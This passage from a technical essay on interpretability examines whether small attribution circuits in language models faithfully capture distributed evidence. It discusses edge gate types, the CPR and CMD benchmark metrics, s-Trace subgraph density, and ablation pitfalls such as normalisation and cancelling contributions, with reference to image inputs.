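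The model still chose the right name about three times in four after losing a 100-edge circuit found by the standard search. Removing circuits found by the two-way search hurt performance more, so backups that the standard search missed probably explain some of the remaining performance. The rest could come from further backups or from many small contributions, which the test can't distinguish. The equivalent result for an image would be a model that still answers "denim" after losing every feature in its readable graph.

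### How often connections add up

Chen and colleagues also use the two-way search to sort edges into their three gates. Edges that matter only when corrupted belong to AND gates, and those that matter only when restored belong to OR gates. Edges that matter in both directions belong to ADDER gates. Their measurements for pairs of inputs show the difference, with each number giving the effect on the output:

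| Gate | Both inputs kept | Only the first kept | Only the second kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The separate effects of the two ADDER inputs sum to 0.68, close to their joint effect of 0.65. Distributed evidence should produce this pattern, although here only two strong edges produce it.

The proportion of each edge type depends on the search method. In circuits of 5,000 edges, Edge Pruning found 57% to 60% ADDER edges across three text tasks, while ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three types. Chen and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning scores edges individually, which puts AND and OR edges at a disadvantage. If the search finds many more edges in one direction than in the other, some ADDER edges will also appear in only one set and be mislabeled as AND or OR edges.

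Adding up evidence is therefore common among the connections these searches find in text, which makes it more plausible that models do the same with images. But the proportions don't measure how much evidence is distributed, because the searches would probably miss very weak edges.

### How the result changes with circuit size

A score at one size says little about a long tail. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduces, instead scores a series of circuits that contain a growing proportion k of the model's edges. If f(k) is the faithfulness of each circuit, on a scale where 0 means that everything is ablated and 1 matches the full model, the two scores are

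CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Circuits with a high integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) perform the task well, while those with a low integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) behave like the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CMD when the goal is to explain a model's whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is therefore a better choice than CPR for finding missing evidence.

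In the woven-fabric example, the six strong edges, about 2% of the total, bring f to 0.57, and the image edges then raise it steadily to 1. CMD is about 0.22, but it would be below 0.01 if the six edges alone brought f to 1. CMD can therefore detect a long tail, but it is not very sensitive to what happens in a readable graph with under 1% of the edges, because circuits that small can add at most 0.01 to the exact score as long as f stays between 0 and 1. The curve of f against the fraction of edges kept is more informative.

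*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components that oppose the answer, because including them lowers f. This objection is reasonable when CMD is used to rank methods, but for someone reading a single graph, a low f is still a useful sign that the graph understates the model's support for its answer.

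Researchers mostly use the benchmark to rank methods. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that its attribution method achieved the best CMD on three of five tasks on Llama 3.1. Such rankings don't show how much evidence lies in the tail.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured the tail more directly. In their graphs, a node is the state of one token at one stage of the model, and an edge is a single operation, such as one attention head carrying information between two tokens. A 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads gives about 5 million edges.

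Kervadec and colleagues' method, s-Trace, selects a subgraph with a chosen number of edges. It starts from the last token's final state and scores each incoming edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of everything arriving at that node. It adds the highest-scoring edge, then considers the edges into that edge's source along with those remaining, and repeats until it reaches the chosen number. The researchers then set all other edges to zero and compared the output probabilities with the full model's. They tested 26 subgraph sizes on ten models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, using about 5,000 passages that averaged 40 words.

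About 0.1% of the edges (about 5,000 in the 100-token example) were enough to recover the most likely next token, and 1% (about 50,000) recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Going beyond 60% took about another tenfold increase in edges. Each additional edge helped only slightly, and the later additions came mostly from later layers and increasingly from attention. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that this stage adds up many relatively independent paths.

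A small graph may therefore explain why the model ranked "denim" first while omitting much of what determines the size of its lead over "corduroy". But s-Trace also ranks edges one at a time, so it would add weak image edges late even if their sum is large. For this reason, Kervadec and colleagues treat their subgraph sizes as upper bounds on the size of the smallest faithful subgraph.

They also ran the reverse test, setting only the selected MLP and attention edges to zero. The output changed little when they selected less than 0.01% of the graph, but changed greatly when they selected more. They don't report removing the same number of other edges for comparison, so general damage may explain part of the change.

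### Small circuits that reproduce the output by accident

A small circuit can also give the right output for the wrong reason. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights fixed at zero and pruned them to find circuits for simple tasks (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a replication that found small, readable circuits but gives reasons to distrust them.

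One test used a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this over 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Other circuits gave the right answers on the sentences used for pruning but failed on slightly different ones that the full model usually completed correctly.

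Part of the problem is that normalisation can hide the loss of distributed evidence. Suppose 256 nodes each add 0.01 to the correct answer and the circuit keeps only 64 of them. Their sum falls from 2.56 to 0.64. If pruning also shrinks the whole activation vector to a quarter of its length, the final normalisation scales it back up and the support returns to 2.56, so the other 192 nodes appear unnecessary. When the researcher froze normalisation at the original model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing it made one model's circuits generalise better to new sentences and another's generalise worse.

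A commenter on the post raised a second problem, which they had also seen in other pruned graphs. A search that can ablate any of many nodes can remove important ones whose effects cancel, so the circuit still gives the right output even though the ablated nodes matter a great deal.

The commenter's remedy is to ablate only some of the discarded nodes at a time, chosen either at random or by an adversarial search for the most damaging subset. Suppose the discarded part has 80 contributions of +0.01 and 80 of −0.01. Removing all of them doesn't change the result. Removing a random half typically changes it by only about 0.06, so random choice would be a weak test here. An adversarial search could find the subset containing only the positive contributions, and removing that subset would lower the result by 0.8.

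But an adversary would find a damaging subset even if the signs were pure noise, so the commenter requires the adversary to choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. For images, the subset should probably consist of features rather than positions, because the same weave can appear anywhere in a photograph.

Another commenter questioned the post's use of earlier findings that pruning can extract working circuits from networks with random weights. The commenter compared this to searching scrap metal until a usable screw turns up, which wouldn't show that the shape of a real screw is unrelated to its purpose. The commenter also linked the findings to the lottery ticket hypothesis, but withdrew that comparison when someone pointed out that the hypothesis concerns subnetworks that researchers then train. A third response reported that using averages usually gave smaller circuits than using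 zeros, the opposite of the post's finding.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a model's weights into small components and tests them with adversarial ablations. The model has only 67 million parameters and works with text, so this is early evidence for the approach.

The post predicts that attribution graphs will be more faithful than these circuits because their pruning doesn't directly optimise the output, but it calls for someone to check. The prediction is reasonable for cancellation produced by optimisation, but pruning by influence can still remove cancelling contributions by chance, and errors can enter before pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model, cross-layer transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step contributions. A graph built with them might therefore show contributions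 from many parts of an image being added together when the model combined them in stages.

### From short prompts to images

The warnings about ablation should apply to images at least as strongly as to text. They concern tests that remove many components at once, and an image residual can contain hundreds of thousands. Replacement values and normalisation have the same effects whether the components came from words or image patches.

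The 0.1% figure is much less likely to carry over. The number of possible attention edges grows with the square of the number of tokens, so an input of 300 tokens has about 36 times as many as one of 50. The necessary share could be far below 0.1% if the evidence comes from one button, or much larger if it comes from the whole cloth.

In text, Kervadec and colleagues got similar results whether they removed attention edges before or after the softmax. This may not hold for images. With an even texture, the two methods should give different results, because only removal before the softmax lets the remaining image tokens compensate for the lost ones.

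The tests on the recipient task also depend on short, fixed sentences in which the names appear at known positions and changing one word can change the answer. The position-specific scores of Miller and colleagues and the gate proportions of Chen and colleagues both rely on this structure, which a photograph of cloth lacks. None of these experiments used a text task with more widely spread evidence, such as judging the tone of a letter.
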